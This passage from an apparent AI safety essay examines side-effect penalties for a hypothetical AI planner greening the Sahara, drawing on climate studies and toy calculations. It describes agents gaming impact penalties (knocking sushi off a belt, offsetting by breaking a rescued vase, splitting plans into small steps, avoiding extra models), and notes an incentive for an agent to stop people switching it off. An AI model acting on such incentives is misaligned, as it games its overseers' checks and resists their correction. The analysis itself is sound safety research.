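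Philosophers and climate scientists disagree about how often this happens. Erica Thompson named the problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Thompson, Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and others argue that even a slight structural error in a nonlinear model compromises the probabilities it gives to decision-makers, and that anyone who wants to rely on such a model must first show that it is immune. They base this on a mathematical result about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations preserves its overall pattern of behaviour, and they argue that few nonlinear systems are.

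Nabergall and colleagues think this proves too little. In the strong form of the butterfly effect, almost all nearby starting points lead to very different futures, and the gap grows exponentially. A lack of structural stability doesn't imply anything comparable about most small changes to the equations. It isn't clear what "most" would even mean for equations, because mathematicians have no way to measure a set of them that is as natural as the one they use for starting points.

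Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural errors can be serious. A model of airflow without viscosity can't explain how planes fly, and a model without chemistry on the surfaces of polar clouds would never produce the ozone hole. They also accept that structural errors are the main reason errors grow in weather forecasts. But modellers find that small adjustments usually leave the simulated climate much the same, so Nabergall and colleagues recommend judging each case on its evidence.

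Judging forecasts case by case seems the better policy for an impact measure. If any structural error made a forecast useless, the planner could predict the effects of improving farms no better than those of greening the Sahara, and the penalty couldn't help it choose between them. Under the case-by-case policy, it can rely somewhat on the prediction of more rain in North Africa, which all these models share, and much less on any prediction about hurricanes.

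### Four ways to combine two forecasts

Suppose the planner gives equal weight to two climate models. One predicts that greening the Sahara would increase the number of Atlantic storms by 50%, and the other predicts a decrease of 50%. The planner could average the forecasts and then measure the change, which gives zero, or measure the size of the change in each model and then average, which gives 50%.

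A worst-case rule uses the largest change that any model predicts. With x for the change predicted by each model and p for the planner's trust in it,

|Σ p·x| ≤ Σ p·|x| ≤ max |x|

Averaging the forecasts therefore never gives a larger penalty than averaging their sizes, which never gives a larger penalty than using the worst case. The first two penalties are equal when all the models agree on the direction of change. A fourth rule penalises only losses, which here are additional storms, and averages them.

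The table uses the task rewards from the first section, 10 for greening the Sahara and 6 for improving farms. To isolate the hurricanes, it assumes that neither plan has any other side effects and that improving farms doesn't affect storms.

| Toy numbers, with β = 10 | Deviation | Score for greening the Sahara | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the forecasts, then measure | 0 | 10 | Green the Sahara |
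| Measure each forecast, then average | 0.5 | 5 | Improve farms |
| Largest change in either forecast | 0.5 | 5 | Improve farms |
| Average of the increases only | 0.25 | 7.5 | Green the Sahara |

Averaging the forecasts before applying the penalty is a mistake, because the planner then acts as if both models predicted no change in the number of storms, when neither does. Penalising only losses doesn't fix this, because the average shows no increase in storms to penalise.

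Comparing whole ranges of futures, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, avoids the problem. Suppose the Atlantic averages 10 storms a year without the planting, and either 15 or 5 with it, depending on which of two equally likely models is right. The expected number with the planting is still 10. But if storms occur at random around those averages, the chance of a year with at least 15 storms rises from 8% to 27%, and the chance of 5 or fewer rises from 7% to 31%.

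Penalising only losses fits what most people want from hurricanes better than penalising every change, though fewer storms also has a downside, because hurricanes bring rain to farms and reservoirs. It also makes the penalty depend more on how much the planner trusts each model. If the planner gave the model with fewer storms a weight of 90%, the penalty would fall from 2.5 points to 0.5, whereas a penalty on the average size of the change would stay at 5.

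### The price of the worst case

The worst-case rule and the average-size rule give the same penalty when two models predict equally large changes. They differ when one model is an outlier. Suppose nine of ten equally trusted models predict no change and the tenth predicts 50% more storms. The average size of the change is 5%, so greening the Sahara loses half a point and scores 9.5. Under the worst-case rule it loses 5 points, so the planner improves farms instead, which scores 3.5 points less than greening does under the average rule.

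That might be reasonable if β understates how bad 50% more storms would be. But the designer could then raise the penalty for that outcome directly, whereas the worst-case rule raises the penalty for every outlier, including those caused by faulty models or short runs.

The penalty also becomes stricter as the planner consults more models. Suppose a project has no effect on storms, but each model's estimate of the change has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest apparent change averages about 8% with one model and 19% with ten. If the project is worth 1.5 points and β is 10, the planner would usually approve it after consulting one model and usually reject it after consulting ten.

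This gives the planner a bad incentive if it chooses its own models. Under the worst-case rule, another model can only raise the penalty or leave it unchanged, so the planner does best by not looking for one. If it averages the forecasts first, it can look for models whose errors cancel out. People should therefore choose the models and how much to trust each one before the planner proposes anything. They could also exclude models that fail basic tests, but a strict test of how well models reproduce today's hurricane numbers might exclude EC-Earth and its forecast of more storms.

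When inaction is the baseline, the worst-case rule also favours doing nothing, which has zero deviation in every model. The less scientists know about a region, the more the planner prefers to leave it alone, even if that is dangerous.

### When to ask people

Lindner and colleagues suggested that a high penalty could prompt the planner to ask its designer for guidance. That won't work here if the planner averages the forecasts first, because the penalty is zero when people would most want to know about the disagreement. The planner would need to report the spread of its forecasts separately.

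It is better for the planner to stop only when the best plan depends on which climate model is right, because the models disagree about almost everything to some extent. Under the rule that penalises only losses, the best plan does depend on the model. If the first model is right, farms are the better plan, scoring 6 against 5 for greening the Sahara. Greening scores 10 and is the better plan if the second model is right.

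We can use the same numbers to calculate the value to the planner of learning which climate model is right. Without knowing, it greens the Sahara for an expected score of 7.5. If it could find out first, it would score 6 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 8. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as half a point to find out. Under a penalty on the size of the change, it would choose farms whichever model was right, so the answer would have no value to it, even though it would matter a great deal to people in the Caribbean.

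A small trial in the desert probably wouldn't show how the full planting would affect hurricanes. Suppose the full planting raises the average number of storms from 10 to 15 a year, and a trial a tenth as large has a tenth of the effect. If we compared equal periods before and after planting, each period would have to last about four years for the increase from the full planting to equal two standard errors, and about 330 years for the increase from the trial. Because the climate doesn't respond linearly, the trial might also have no effect on hurricanes.

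Simulations would be faster. Scientists could run the atmospheric model used by Ou and colleagues with the sea temperatures from the EC-Earth runs. If the storms reappeared, the two groups' disagreement would be mainly about the ocean; otherwise, it would be about wind and moisture. The planner could propose this experiment and wait for the result, since mature vegetation across a desert would be hard to remove if the forecast were wrong.

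Some uncertainty might remain after that. The governments and the people in the storms' path would then have to decide how much hurricane risk to accept in exchange for rain in North Africa. The planner can give them the odds under each model, but it can't determine what risk they would accept from any rule for combining the forecasts.

Agreement among models isn't a reliable signal to go ahead either. Most of the El Niño simulations agreed on the direction of change, which is some reassurance, but models can share an error, such as the shortage of North African rain that *ClimateBench v2.0* tests for. A planner that asked for help only when its models disagreed might never ask about that rain, so it would also need to check them against evidence from outside the models, such as old lake levels and pollen.

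## Slow changes in the ocean and the Arctic: baselines, discounting and later repair

Cave deposits and lake mud can show when a change in climate began and ended, but most of the simulations described so far show only the climate after it has settled. An impact measure needs the timing, since shrubs planted this year might not alter the Atlantic Ocean for decades. A penalty can also depend strongly on how long an effect takes to appear and hardly at all on how long it lasts, or the reverse.

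### A warmer Arctic

*Arctic climate response to the termination of the African Humid Period* (Muschitiello, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compares temperature reconstructions with a coupled model and concludes that the loss of Saharan vegetation between 5,500 and 5,000 years ago cooled the Arctic. It attributes the cooling to the atmosphere and ocean carrying less heat from the tropics towards the pole once the desert returned. Greening the desert should increase this heat transport and warm the Arctic.

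Other researchers have proposed the reverse, that cooling in the north changed the winds over Africa and dried the Sahara. Tiwari, Pausata and colleagues (2024), in *Northern African vegetation and land cover changes led to increased Arctic warming*, tested both directions. In four coupled models, the Arctic warmed considerably more when the mid-Holocene simulation included a green Sahara. In an atmosphere-only model, changes in Arctic temperature did alter the winds over northern Africa, but too weakly to contribute much to the drying. That model couldn't show a slower influence through the ocean, so the second test is less complete than the first. Still, the results favour an effect of the Sahara on the Arctic, which is the direction relevant to the planner.

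Solar panels seem to have a similar effect. *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* reports warming and sea-ice loss, particularly in the Arctic, because more heat moves towards the pole. Deciduous forests also spread north, which would probably add to the warming because forests are darker than snow. In other simulations, larger forests in Eurasia bring rain to northern Africa. The planner could therefore start a feedback loop that develops only as fast as forests grow.

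It is uncertain how strongly the Arctic would respond today. Gaetani and colleagues also found stronger warming with a green Sahara. In winter the warming peaked in the Arctic, presumably because sea ice was lost. But in their model, the stronger summer sun of 6,000 years ago had already melted some of that ice, and greenhouse gases have melted some of the ice there today.

### Winds and ocean currents further south

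The North Atlantic Oscillation is a seesaw in air pressure that affects how mild and wet European winters are. In the simulations by Gaetani and colleagues, the old orbit pushed it towards its negative phase, which tends to bring colder winters to northern Europe. With shrubs added, it shifted further in winter, but a shift that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if the shrubs had no effect. In summer the shrubs made no detectable difference.

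The comparison with ancient evidence gives even less reason for confidence. Gaetani and colleagues scored the agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The highest score for any region was 0.28, for rainfall in Asia with a green Sahara. In every other case, the version with a desert scored at least as well. The low scores may partly reflect the evidence, which is patchy and sometimes contradictory. A planner would need very wide margins of error on its forecasts for European winters.

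The ocean could respond more slowly. In the Atlantic overturning circulation, warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. When Gaetani and colleagues added the shrubs, the North Atlantic warmed strongly, and they suggested that this circulation might have changed. They cited simulations by Zhang and colleagues in which a green Sahara strengthened the circulation.

In one coupled model, planting trees elsewhere had the opposite effect. The overturning weakened by 22% when forests replaced the world's grassland, shrubs and farmland. Those simulations left the deserts mostly bare, so they don't predict what the planner would cause, but they are useful here because the modellers followed the response from the beginning.

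For the first 40 years, the atmosphere and the ocean contributed about equally to a drop in the heat moving north through the middle latitudes. Then the overturning slowed further and the ocean's share grew. After roughly a century, the atmosphere was carrying almost as much heat as before the planting, and nearly all the shortfall was in the ocean. The climate still hadn't fully settled after 300 years. A 40-year forecast would therefore have been wrong about where the change would end up, even though it correctly showed less heat moving north.

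### A drought that lasted 1,900 years

The best evidence on how long a distant effect might last comes from a cave in northern Laos. In *End of Green Sahara amplified mid- to late Holocene megadroughts*, Griffiths, Johnson and colleagues (2020) analysed three stalagmites, whose chemistry records how much water seeped into the cave. The area dried abruptly about 5,100 years ago, and two of the stalagmites stopped growing around that time. The period from 5,110 to 3,250 years ago was among the driest in the 9,500-year record.

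The drying in Laos and in East Africa was probably simultaneous, according to a statistical test that dated both to 4,998 ± 76 years ago. That margin is too wide to show whether the drought followed the loss of the vegetation within ten years or within fifty. The drought also built up in two steps and didn't peak until about 3,700 years ago, so even a correct start date would have been little help in predicting the peak.

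In the EC-Earth simulations that Griffiths and colleagues used, removing the Saharan shrubs and adding dust moved the Walker circulation east, cooled the Indian Ocean and weakened the monsoon over northern mainland Southeast Asia. However, rain returned to Laos around 3,000 years ago while the Sahara stayed dry, so the desert alone can't explain the changes in rainfall there. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that dust decreased after about 3,500 years ago and other influences took over.

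The link looks weaker in other models. Wolf, Ersek and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering local and regional hydroclimate resolves contradicting evidence on the Asian monsoon*, found a dry period from about 5,000 to 3,200 years ago in a stalagmite from central Vietnam, where most rain falls in autumn. Of the three models they compared, EC-Earth dried the region most when the Sahara lost its plants. Another made summers wetter in northern Southeast Asia but left annual rainfall on the mainland about the same, and the third showed no significant change in the amount of rain. It is therefore still uncertain how much the Sahara contributed to this well-established drought.

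If the link is real, it would work in reverse when the planner greens the Sahara, and Laos might get more rain. But if people stopped tending the shrubs after a century and the desert returned, Laos could lose that rain after its farmers had come to depend on it.

### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

A starting-state baseline would count any Arctic ice lost by year 100, but it would also penalise the planner for ice that melted because of other people's emissions.

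Krakovna and colleagues showed how the starting state baseline affects an agent's behaviour in a gridworld called the Sushi environment. A conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility knocked the sushi off the belt, because eating it is an irreversible change. Agents with no penalty usually left it alone, so the penalty caused the interference. A planner with the same baseline might likewise try to shut down other countries' factories to keep the Arctic frozen.

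The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the warming that other people cause is in both the baseline and the outcome compared with it. Agents with either the inaction or the stepwise baseline left the sushi on the belt.

The inaction baseline failed in the Vase environment, where a belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off. With discounted relative reachability, it lifted the vase, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt to break. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so saving it counted as a deviation. AI safety researchers call it offsetting when an agent undoes its earlier effects to return to the baseline.

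Undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting when it penalised only losses. Lifting a vase is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for lifting it and had nothing to gain by putting it back. The stepwise baseline prevented offsetting with every measure tested, because it penalises each action once, when the agent takes it.

The planner could undo its own work, as in the vase example, but on a larger scale. If the governments gave it the whole reward on the day North African rainfall reached the target, it would then have a reason to pull up the shrubs and restore the desert. The inaction baseline also penalizes the planner only when an effect appears, so a planner whose job ends in year 30 receives no penalty for an ocean current that changes in year 100.

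A stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts can penalize that change at the time of planting, before it happens. To do this, the planner needs reliable forecasts of the future with and without the planting. The gridworld agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, but nobody has such a model of the Arctic.

### How much a distant year counts

To turn a whole rollout into one number, Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over its steps:

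RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k V(s_k)

The sum runs from k = 0 onwards. Here s_k is the state of the world after k steps of inaction starting from s, and V is whatever quantity the measure uses, such as how easily the agent could still reach a state with plenty of Arctic ice. The planner calculates RV with and without its latest action and compares the two.

The weights (1 − γ)γ^k add up to 1. If V drops permanently by one unit from step D onwards, RV drops by

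(1 − γ)(γ^D + γ^(D+1) + …) = γ^D

This γ discounts the time until an effect appears. It is separate from the discount inside reachability, which applies to the time an agent would need to restore a state.

| Permanent change that begins after 100 years | Weight |
|---|---|
| Yearly steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Yearly steps, γ = 0.95 | 0.006 |
| Monthly steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.000006 |

The top and bottom rows describe the same change with the same γ and differ only in the length of a step. With β at 10, the penalty for losing one unit would be 3.7 points if the planner acts once a year and practically zero if it acts once a month. To make the penalties match, a designer would have to raise the monthly γ to about 0.9992. A designer could easily overlook this adjustment when moving a penalty from a gridworld, where a step has no fixed length, to a real project.

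An effect that begins after D steps and lasts L steps has a weight of γ^D(1 − γ^L), so a longer delay lowers the weight, while a longer duration can raise it only as far as γ^D.

| Toy cases with yearly steps | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins now, lasts 10 years | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Begins after 100 years, lasts 50 years | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Begins after 100 years, permanent | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
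| Begins after 300 years, permanent | 0.0000002 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

At γ = 0.95, a ten-year dry spell that begins now counts nearly 70 times as much as a permanent change that begins in a century. At γ = 0.999, the permanent change counts about 90 times as much as the dry spell. That ratio may be fair, but with β at 10 the penalty for the dry spell would be only a tenth of a point, so the designer would also have to raise β. At γ = 0.99, a drought as long as the one in Laos counts practically as much as a permanent one.

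High values of γ also require long simulations. With γ = 0.99 and yearly steps, the planner must simulate about 460 years to cover 99% of the weight, and it needs two such simulations for every action it considers.

Comparing the two rollouts at a single future step takes less computation, and Alexander Turner and colleagues did this in early work on attainable utility preservation. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses anything that happens after the chosen step. If the planner compares the futures at year 50, a change in year 100 adds nothing to the penalty. A late comparison misses effects that have already passed. In the forestation simulations, the atmosphere's heat transport fell noticeably in the early decades, but a check after 150 years would have found almost no change.

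### Seedlings that nobody waters

Inaction rollouts have another problem, which matters more for greening the Sahara than for protecting a vase. Lindner and colleagues point out that the agent in the rollout takes one action and then does nothing, so an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. Similarly, a planner that plants seedlings in the Sahara can't plan to water them.

Suppose young shrubs in the desert die within two years unless someone waters them. In the rollout with this year's planting, the shrubs die and the desert returns. This future differs only briefly from the rollout without the planting, and the predicted change in the Arctic appears in neither. The same is true when the planner evaluates each later year of watering, because one more year of watering only delays the desert's return by a year. The planner could then keep the Sahara green for two centuries without being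 penalized for the effects of doing so.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a different policy in the rollout, such as the agent's current one. The planner would then have to count the watering it intends to do. But if at every step it compares the full plan with stopping, it is penalized for the whole project again each year, and the designer would have to find a way to spread the penalty over the years.

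Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a motorway, where inaction means a crash. If the planner already supplied water to farms and towns along the desert's edge, shutting off the pumps would be a poor choice of harmless default.

### The open door and the unfinished reactor

The planner may also discover an effect decades after causing it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses an example about a door to show that the stepwise baseline deals badly with this.

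An agent has to leave a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the inaction rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent receives a penalty, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. Closing the door takes time and earns no reward, so the agent leaves it open.

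Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more alarming case. An AI has built most of a nuclear power plant but hasn't yet added the safety features. The plant will soon start running, and without those features it will release dangerous radiation. A stepwise baseline treats that release as the normal course of events, so the AI has no reason to prevent it.

In the door example, the agent at least foresaw the damage and received a penalty for it once. Suppose instead that the planner's climate model failed to predict any warming in the Arctic. The planner received no penalty for that warming when it planted the shrubs. When a better model reveals the warming 30 years later, the shrubs are already part of the baseline, so the planner still receives no penalty.

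In the next table, we assume that the old shrubs will cause a deviation of 0.4 in the Arctic unless the planner thins them out, which lowers the task reward by 1 point and completely prevents the warming.

| Toy numbers, with β = 10 | Leave the shrubs | Thin them out |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, penalising only losses | 0 | −1 |
| Stepwise baseline, penalising any change | 0 | −5 |
| Inaction baseline from the start | −4 | −1 |

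Only the inaction baseline leads the planner to thin them out. A stepwise measure that penalises every change counts the repair as an impact, because the repair moves the world away from the damage that would otherwise have happened.

The incentive to repair side effects could lead to new ones. If thinning the shrubs reduced rainfall too much, the planner might try another way to cool the Arctic, such as spraying reflective particles into the air. This could bring the ice back towards the baseline while disturbing something the penalty doesn't measure.

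### Preparing for an unknown next task

To keep the incentive to repair, Krakovna and colleagues propose that the agent should imagine receiving another, unknown task in the same world after the present one. If it has broken the vase, it can't do a later task that involves putting flowers in it. The agent receives an extra reward:

r_aux(s) = β D Σ F(i) V_i(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of task i, which is the same for every task. V_i(s) is the reachability of the task's state from s, calculated as in relative reachability. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

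On its own, this reward would again lead the agent to take the sushi from the person who is about to eat it, because a future task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the world as it would be if the real agent had done nothing since the beginning. Both agents pursue the same goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have reached it. V_i becomes the expected value of γ^max(N, N′), where N and N′ are the numbers of steps that the real agent and the reference agent need to reach the goal.

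As a toy example, let the future task be to restore a certain area of Arctic ice, with yearly steps and γ = 0.99. If restoration would take 10 years in the untouched world and 60 years after the planting, the planting lowers the value of the task from 0.90 to 0.55. The planner can recover the lost value by repairing the damage. It can't gain anything by making the ice easier to restore than in the untouched world, because it would have to wait for the reference agent to finish.

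In gridworlds, the version with the reference agent avoided both side effects and interference. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in a deterministic world, an agent with no task to do can't get more of this extra reward by interfering than by following the baseline. In that case the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so losing a field of dunes can again count as much as losing the Amazon.

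The proof doesn't cover a world with chance in it, and a small calculation shows how it can fail there. Suppose each agent takes either 10 or 50 years to reach some goal, with equal probability and independently of the other. A planner that does nothing has an average value of 0.68, because a 50-year delay for either agent lowers the value. If the planner first builds enough equipment to ensure that it always reaches the goal in 10 years, the average rises to 0.75. It therefore has a reason to transform the world even when it has no task. A planner relying on climate forecasts would have this incentive, because those forecasts are always uncertain.

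The method also measures only what the agent itself could do later, as the formula restated in *Be Considerate* (2021) shows. Because the comparison starts from the beginning, the agent again has a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose to prevent this by rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent loses that reward if it undoes the task.

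Lindner and colleagues see several drawbacks to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that come after the task is complete. Many tasks have no moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The planner's task suits the method better than most in one respect, since the governments want rain every year and could easily reward the planner for it every year. But that gives the planner a very long stream of rewards to protect.

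Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that permits only desirable offsetting. The agent could close the door, which it opened only to get to the shop, but could not break the vase it rescued, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. They suggest drawing a graph of causes and effects and forbidding the agent to interfere with anything downstream of the goal.

A rule that forbids the planner to repair the effects of achieving its goal is hard to apply to the Sahara. The goal is rain, and water vapour releases heat as it condenses into rain. That heat helps drive the winds that reach distant regions, so some of the Arctic warming results from achieving the goal, and the rule would forbid the planner to repair it.

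### If the Sahara turns green anyway

All of these comparisons assume that the Sahara would remain a desert without the planner, which may be wrong. The news item *African Sahara 'greening' can alter Northern Hemisphere climate* mentions reports that climate change is moving weather systems north across Africa, bringing heavier rain and corridors of vegetation to the desert. We would need much better evidence to say how far this will go, but the penalty is sensitive to the answer.

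If the planner greens an area today that warming would have greened in 50 years, it causes a change that lasts 50 years relative to inaction. With γ = 0.99, the local effects then have a weight of 0.39 instead of 1. If the ocean takes a century to respond, the planner also brings that response forward by 50 years, and its weight in the earlier table is 0.14 instead of 0.37. Climate models tend to produce too little rain in a green Sahara, so they may also underestimate how much the desert would green without the planner. The impact measure would then penalize the planner for changes that would have happened anyway.

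A starting-state baseline would penalise the planner for natural greening, so the planner might try to prevent it. A stepwise baseline updates as the desert changes, but it absorbs the planner's own past effects along with everyone else's, so once the planner has greened half the Sahara, a half-green Sahara becomes the baseline.

The inaction baseline seems the best of the three, though someone has to keep it up to date. If a volcano erupts in year 20 and cools the planet, the simulation of the untouched world should include the eruption, or the impact measure will attribute the cooling to the planner. Emissions are more difficult because the planner can affect them. If countries burn less coal than expected for reasons unrelated to the Sahara, the lower emissions belong in both futures. But if Saharan solar farms replaced those countries' power stations, including the lower emissions in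 both futures would hide an effect of the planner's actions.

The baseline, a Sahara without planting, also becomes harder to check over time. After 80 years it exists only in a simulation, and the penalty depends on the difference between that simulation and the real, shrub-covered desert. The governments could leave some regions unplanted to help check the effects on local rain and dust, but no part of the Arctic could serve as a comparison because the planting would affect all of it.

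## Abrupt shifts between green and dry: penalties on many small steps

The planner would have to plant the Sahara piece by piece over many years, as Africa's Great Green Wall project does in the Sahel. Each piece would barely change the climate, so an impact measure that scores each planting separately might give every one a tiny penalty. Tiny penalties would be fine if the effects added up evenly, but plants in a dry region help to make their own rain, so there may be a level of plant cover beyond which a little more planting turns the whole region green.

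### One desert, two stable states

Bathiany, Claussen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Simple tipping or complex transition?* that stronger feedback between plants and rain makes the change between a green Sahara and a desert more abrupt. If the feedback is strong enough, the change resembles a chair that someone tilts slowly until it falls over. *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023) describes a second feedback, in which plants in dry regions help water soak into the soil, which supports more plants.

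A model with one variable shows how this can produce two stable states. Let v be the share of the desert that plants cover, from 0 to 1, and let annual rainfall in millimetres be

P = P₀ + 250v

P₀ is the rain that would fall on bare desert. The 250 is realistic for at least one climate model. In *Paleoclimate-conditioning reveals a North Africa land-atmosphere tipping point*, Hopcroft and Valdes (2021) found that going from no plant cover to full cover in the north-western Sahara added 276 millimetres of rain a year in the climate of 8,000 years ago and 217 in the climate of 6,000 years ago. The other numbers are toy numbers. Suppose plants need at least 150 millimetres, cover all the ground at 300, and cover a fraction (P − 150)/150 of it in between. If nobody tends them, they spread or die back towards the cover that the rain supports.

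| Toy numbers, with P₀ = 110 | Rainfall | Cover this rain supports | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 110 mm | 0% | Stays desert |
| 30% cover | 185 mm | 23% | Plants die back |
| 40% cover | 210 mm | 40% | Balances, but any nudge upsets it |
| 60% cover | 260 mm | 73% | Plants spread |
| Full cover | 360 mm | 100% | Stays green |

Bare desert and full vegetation cover can both last indefinitely under the same outside conditions, with a threshold at 40% cover between them. *Empirical analysis of vegetation dynamics and the possibility of a catastrophic desertification* (2017) describes the same pattern for vegetation in general.

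The effect of a planting programme therefore differs from the sum of the effects of its parts. If the planner plants only one of two different areas, each covering 30% of the desert, and later stops watering, the desert returns. If it plants both, the plants spread until the whole region is green.

In this model the threshold is at 1.5 − P₀/100, so both states exist only if P₀ is between 50 and 150 millimetres. The feedback must also be strong. If full cover added less than 150 millimetres of rain, there would be one stable state for each value of P₀, and the cover would change smoothly as P₀ changed.

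### How the Green Sahara ended

The Earth's orbit changes gradually, so a sudden end to the Green Sahara would suggest a strong feedback. The classic evidence for a sudden end is Saharan dust on the sea floor off Mauritania. *Abrupt onset and termination of the African Humid Period* (deMenocal, Ortiz and colleagues, 2000) measured this dust in a sediment core at intervals of 50 to 150 years. The dust increased within decades to centuries, about 5,500 years ago, and material from the land has since accumulated nearly 50% faster than during the humid period.

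The humid period both started and ended when summer sunlight was about 4.2% stronger than it is today. If the Sahara had two stable states over a wide range of sunlight, it would have needed more sunlight to turn green than to stay green. The matching values therefore fit a sharp threshold better. However, the core has a gap of about 2,400 years just before the humid period, so it is weaker evidence about the start than about the end.

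The land around Lake Yoa, in north-eastern Chad, dried out much more gradually. In *Climate-Driven Ecosystem Succession in the Sahara* (2008), Kröpelin, Verschuren and colleagues studied 6,000 years of the lake's finely layered mud. Tropical trees declined first, then the grass thinned, and today's desert plants were established by about 2,700 years ago. The team estimates that annual rainfall fell from about 250 millimetres 6,000 years ago to less than 150 by 4,300 years ago and less than 50 by 2,700 years ago, and infers that the feedback was fairly weak. The lake changed quickly, from fresh to salty in about 300 years, but the team attributes this to the lake's own water balance, which probably crossed a local threshold once the lake stopped draining.

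These findings are compatible if the desert spread gradually across the continent. Bathiany and colleagues point out that a slowly moving desert edge can look like a sudden change at any one place, and that the jump in dust off Mauritania could have come from such a shift or from a change in the wind. Differences in soil and plant types also smooth the change over a large area. In their reply to a comment on the Lake Yoa study, Kröpelin and colleagues argue only that the drying wasn't abrupt across all of North Africa, so some regions could still have dried abruptly. The Horn of Africa may be one of them, since Tierney and deMenocal (2013) found that the humid period ended there within centuries.

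Climate models can also produce an abrupt end to the green Sahara, depending on their details. Hopcroft and Valdes ran four versions of one coupled model through the past 10,000 years. Only one had a tipping point. In that version, they had adjusted both the formation of rain clouds and the response of plants to drought, partly to match evidence from 6,000 years ago. But it also reproduced the timing of the drying in three of four ocean cores that they hadn't used for the adjustment.

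In *Green Sahara tipping points in transient climate model simulations of the Holocene*, Hopcroft and Valdes (2022) report that plant cover in the north-western Sahara fell rapidly from about 80% to 35% around 6,100 years ago in their main run. They then tested whether the same climate could support two stable states by starting pairs of simulations with plants on either 95% or 5% of the Sahara. The green version was much wetter while they held the plants fixed, but once the plants could spread or die, both versions reached about the same cover and rainfall within 200 years. They found this in every climate they tested, from 9,000 to 1,000 years ago.

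So the model's plants collapse when the climate changes past a threshold, but the model has no second stable state that planting could reach. If the real Sahara behaves like this, a planted desert will need tending for as long as anyone wants it green. Hopcroft and Valdes acknowledge that their model has few plant types, which may make its changes too abrupt, and that it leaves out fire. In another model, adding fire made the final plant cover depend on the starting cover.

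The newest evidence also suggests that the Green Sahara ended mostly gradually. Claussen and colleagues analysed a different simulation and found a strip along the southern Sahara where vegetation cover fell in steps, on average about four times faster than the orbital change driving it. Ocean dust increased even more abruptly. But nearly all the pollen records show desert-like conditions spreading gradually, although the mix of plants often changed quickly. Claussen and colleagues conclude that the Green Sahara did not "collapse". In *Sahara and boreal forests natural vegetation*, Ragon, Braconnot and Marti (2026) are still investigating whether rapid shifts in their own simulations are tipping points or ordinary variation over centuries.

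A second stable state is therefore possible but not well supported. The planner still has to account for it, because crossing the threshold would make the distant effects of a green Sahara very hard to reverse.

### One hundred plantings

Suppose two stable states do exist, and the planner knows only that P₀ is somewhere between 90 and 130 millimetres. The threshold is then equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 60% cover. The planner intends to make 100 plantings, each covering 1% of the desert. The first 20 can't cross the threshold. Judged before any planting, each of the next 40 has a 2.5% chance of crossing it, and by the 60th the planner is certain to have crossed it.

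Whether a penalty on each planting can prevent this depends on how it treats small probabilities. In the next table, crossing the threshold counts as a deviation of 1 and all other changes count as 0.

| Toy numbers, with β = 10 | Total for 100 separate plantings | Penalty for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the chance of crossing | 10 | 10 |
| In proportion to the square of that chance | 0.25 | 10 |
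| Only if the chance is at least 5% | 0 | 10 |

Splitting the plan into small steps doesn't change the total proportional penalty, but squaring nearly removes the penalty and a minimum removes it completely, even though the programme is certain to transform the Sahara. There are sensible reasons for both rules, since squaring makes large risks count for more and a minimum stops the planner from reacting to noise in its forecasts. Under either rule, though, a planner that noticed the effect of splitting would prefer many small plantings to one large one.

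The minimum would work a little better if the planner could check after each planting whether it had crossed the threshold. Each safe planting rules out one possible position for the threshold, so the next planting is riskier. After 20 safe plantings in the dangerous range, the next one has a 5% chance of crossing, and the planner receives its first penalty. But the planner had a 50% chance of crossing the threshold before then.

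Checking would also be slow, because the plants hardly spread at first. In the model used by Claussen and colleagues, shrubs respond to a change in climate over about 12 years. With that figure, plant cover in the toy model takes about 41 years to grow from one percentage point above the threshold to ten points above it. In that time, a planner that planted 1% of the desert every year would have made another 41 plantings.

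### Extrapolating from the first plantings

All of this assumes that the planner's model allows for a threshold. Suppose instead that the planner extrapolates in a straight line from its first ten plantings. Each planting adds 2.5 millimetres of rain while someone waters it, and the plants die when the watering stops.

If the planner intends to stop after 45 plantings, it predicts 112.5 millimetres of extra rain and expects this to disappear when the watering ends. But if the threshold is at 40%, the region turns completely green, and the extra rain reaches 250 millimetres and stays. For all 100 plantings, the straight-line forecast gives the right amount of rain, 250 millimetres, but wrongly predicts that the desert will return. Assessing the whole plan at once doesn't correct either mistake, because the assessment uses the same forecast.

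Even a careful designer could easily give the planner a world model with no tipping point. Three of the four model versions in the 2021 study had none, including the standard one. Hopcroft and Valdes argue that matching today's climate isn't enough to show that a model handles tipping points correctly, because recent observations don't include any such changes.

### After the crossing

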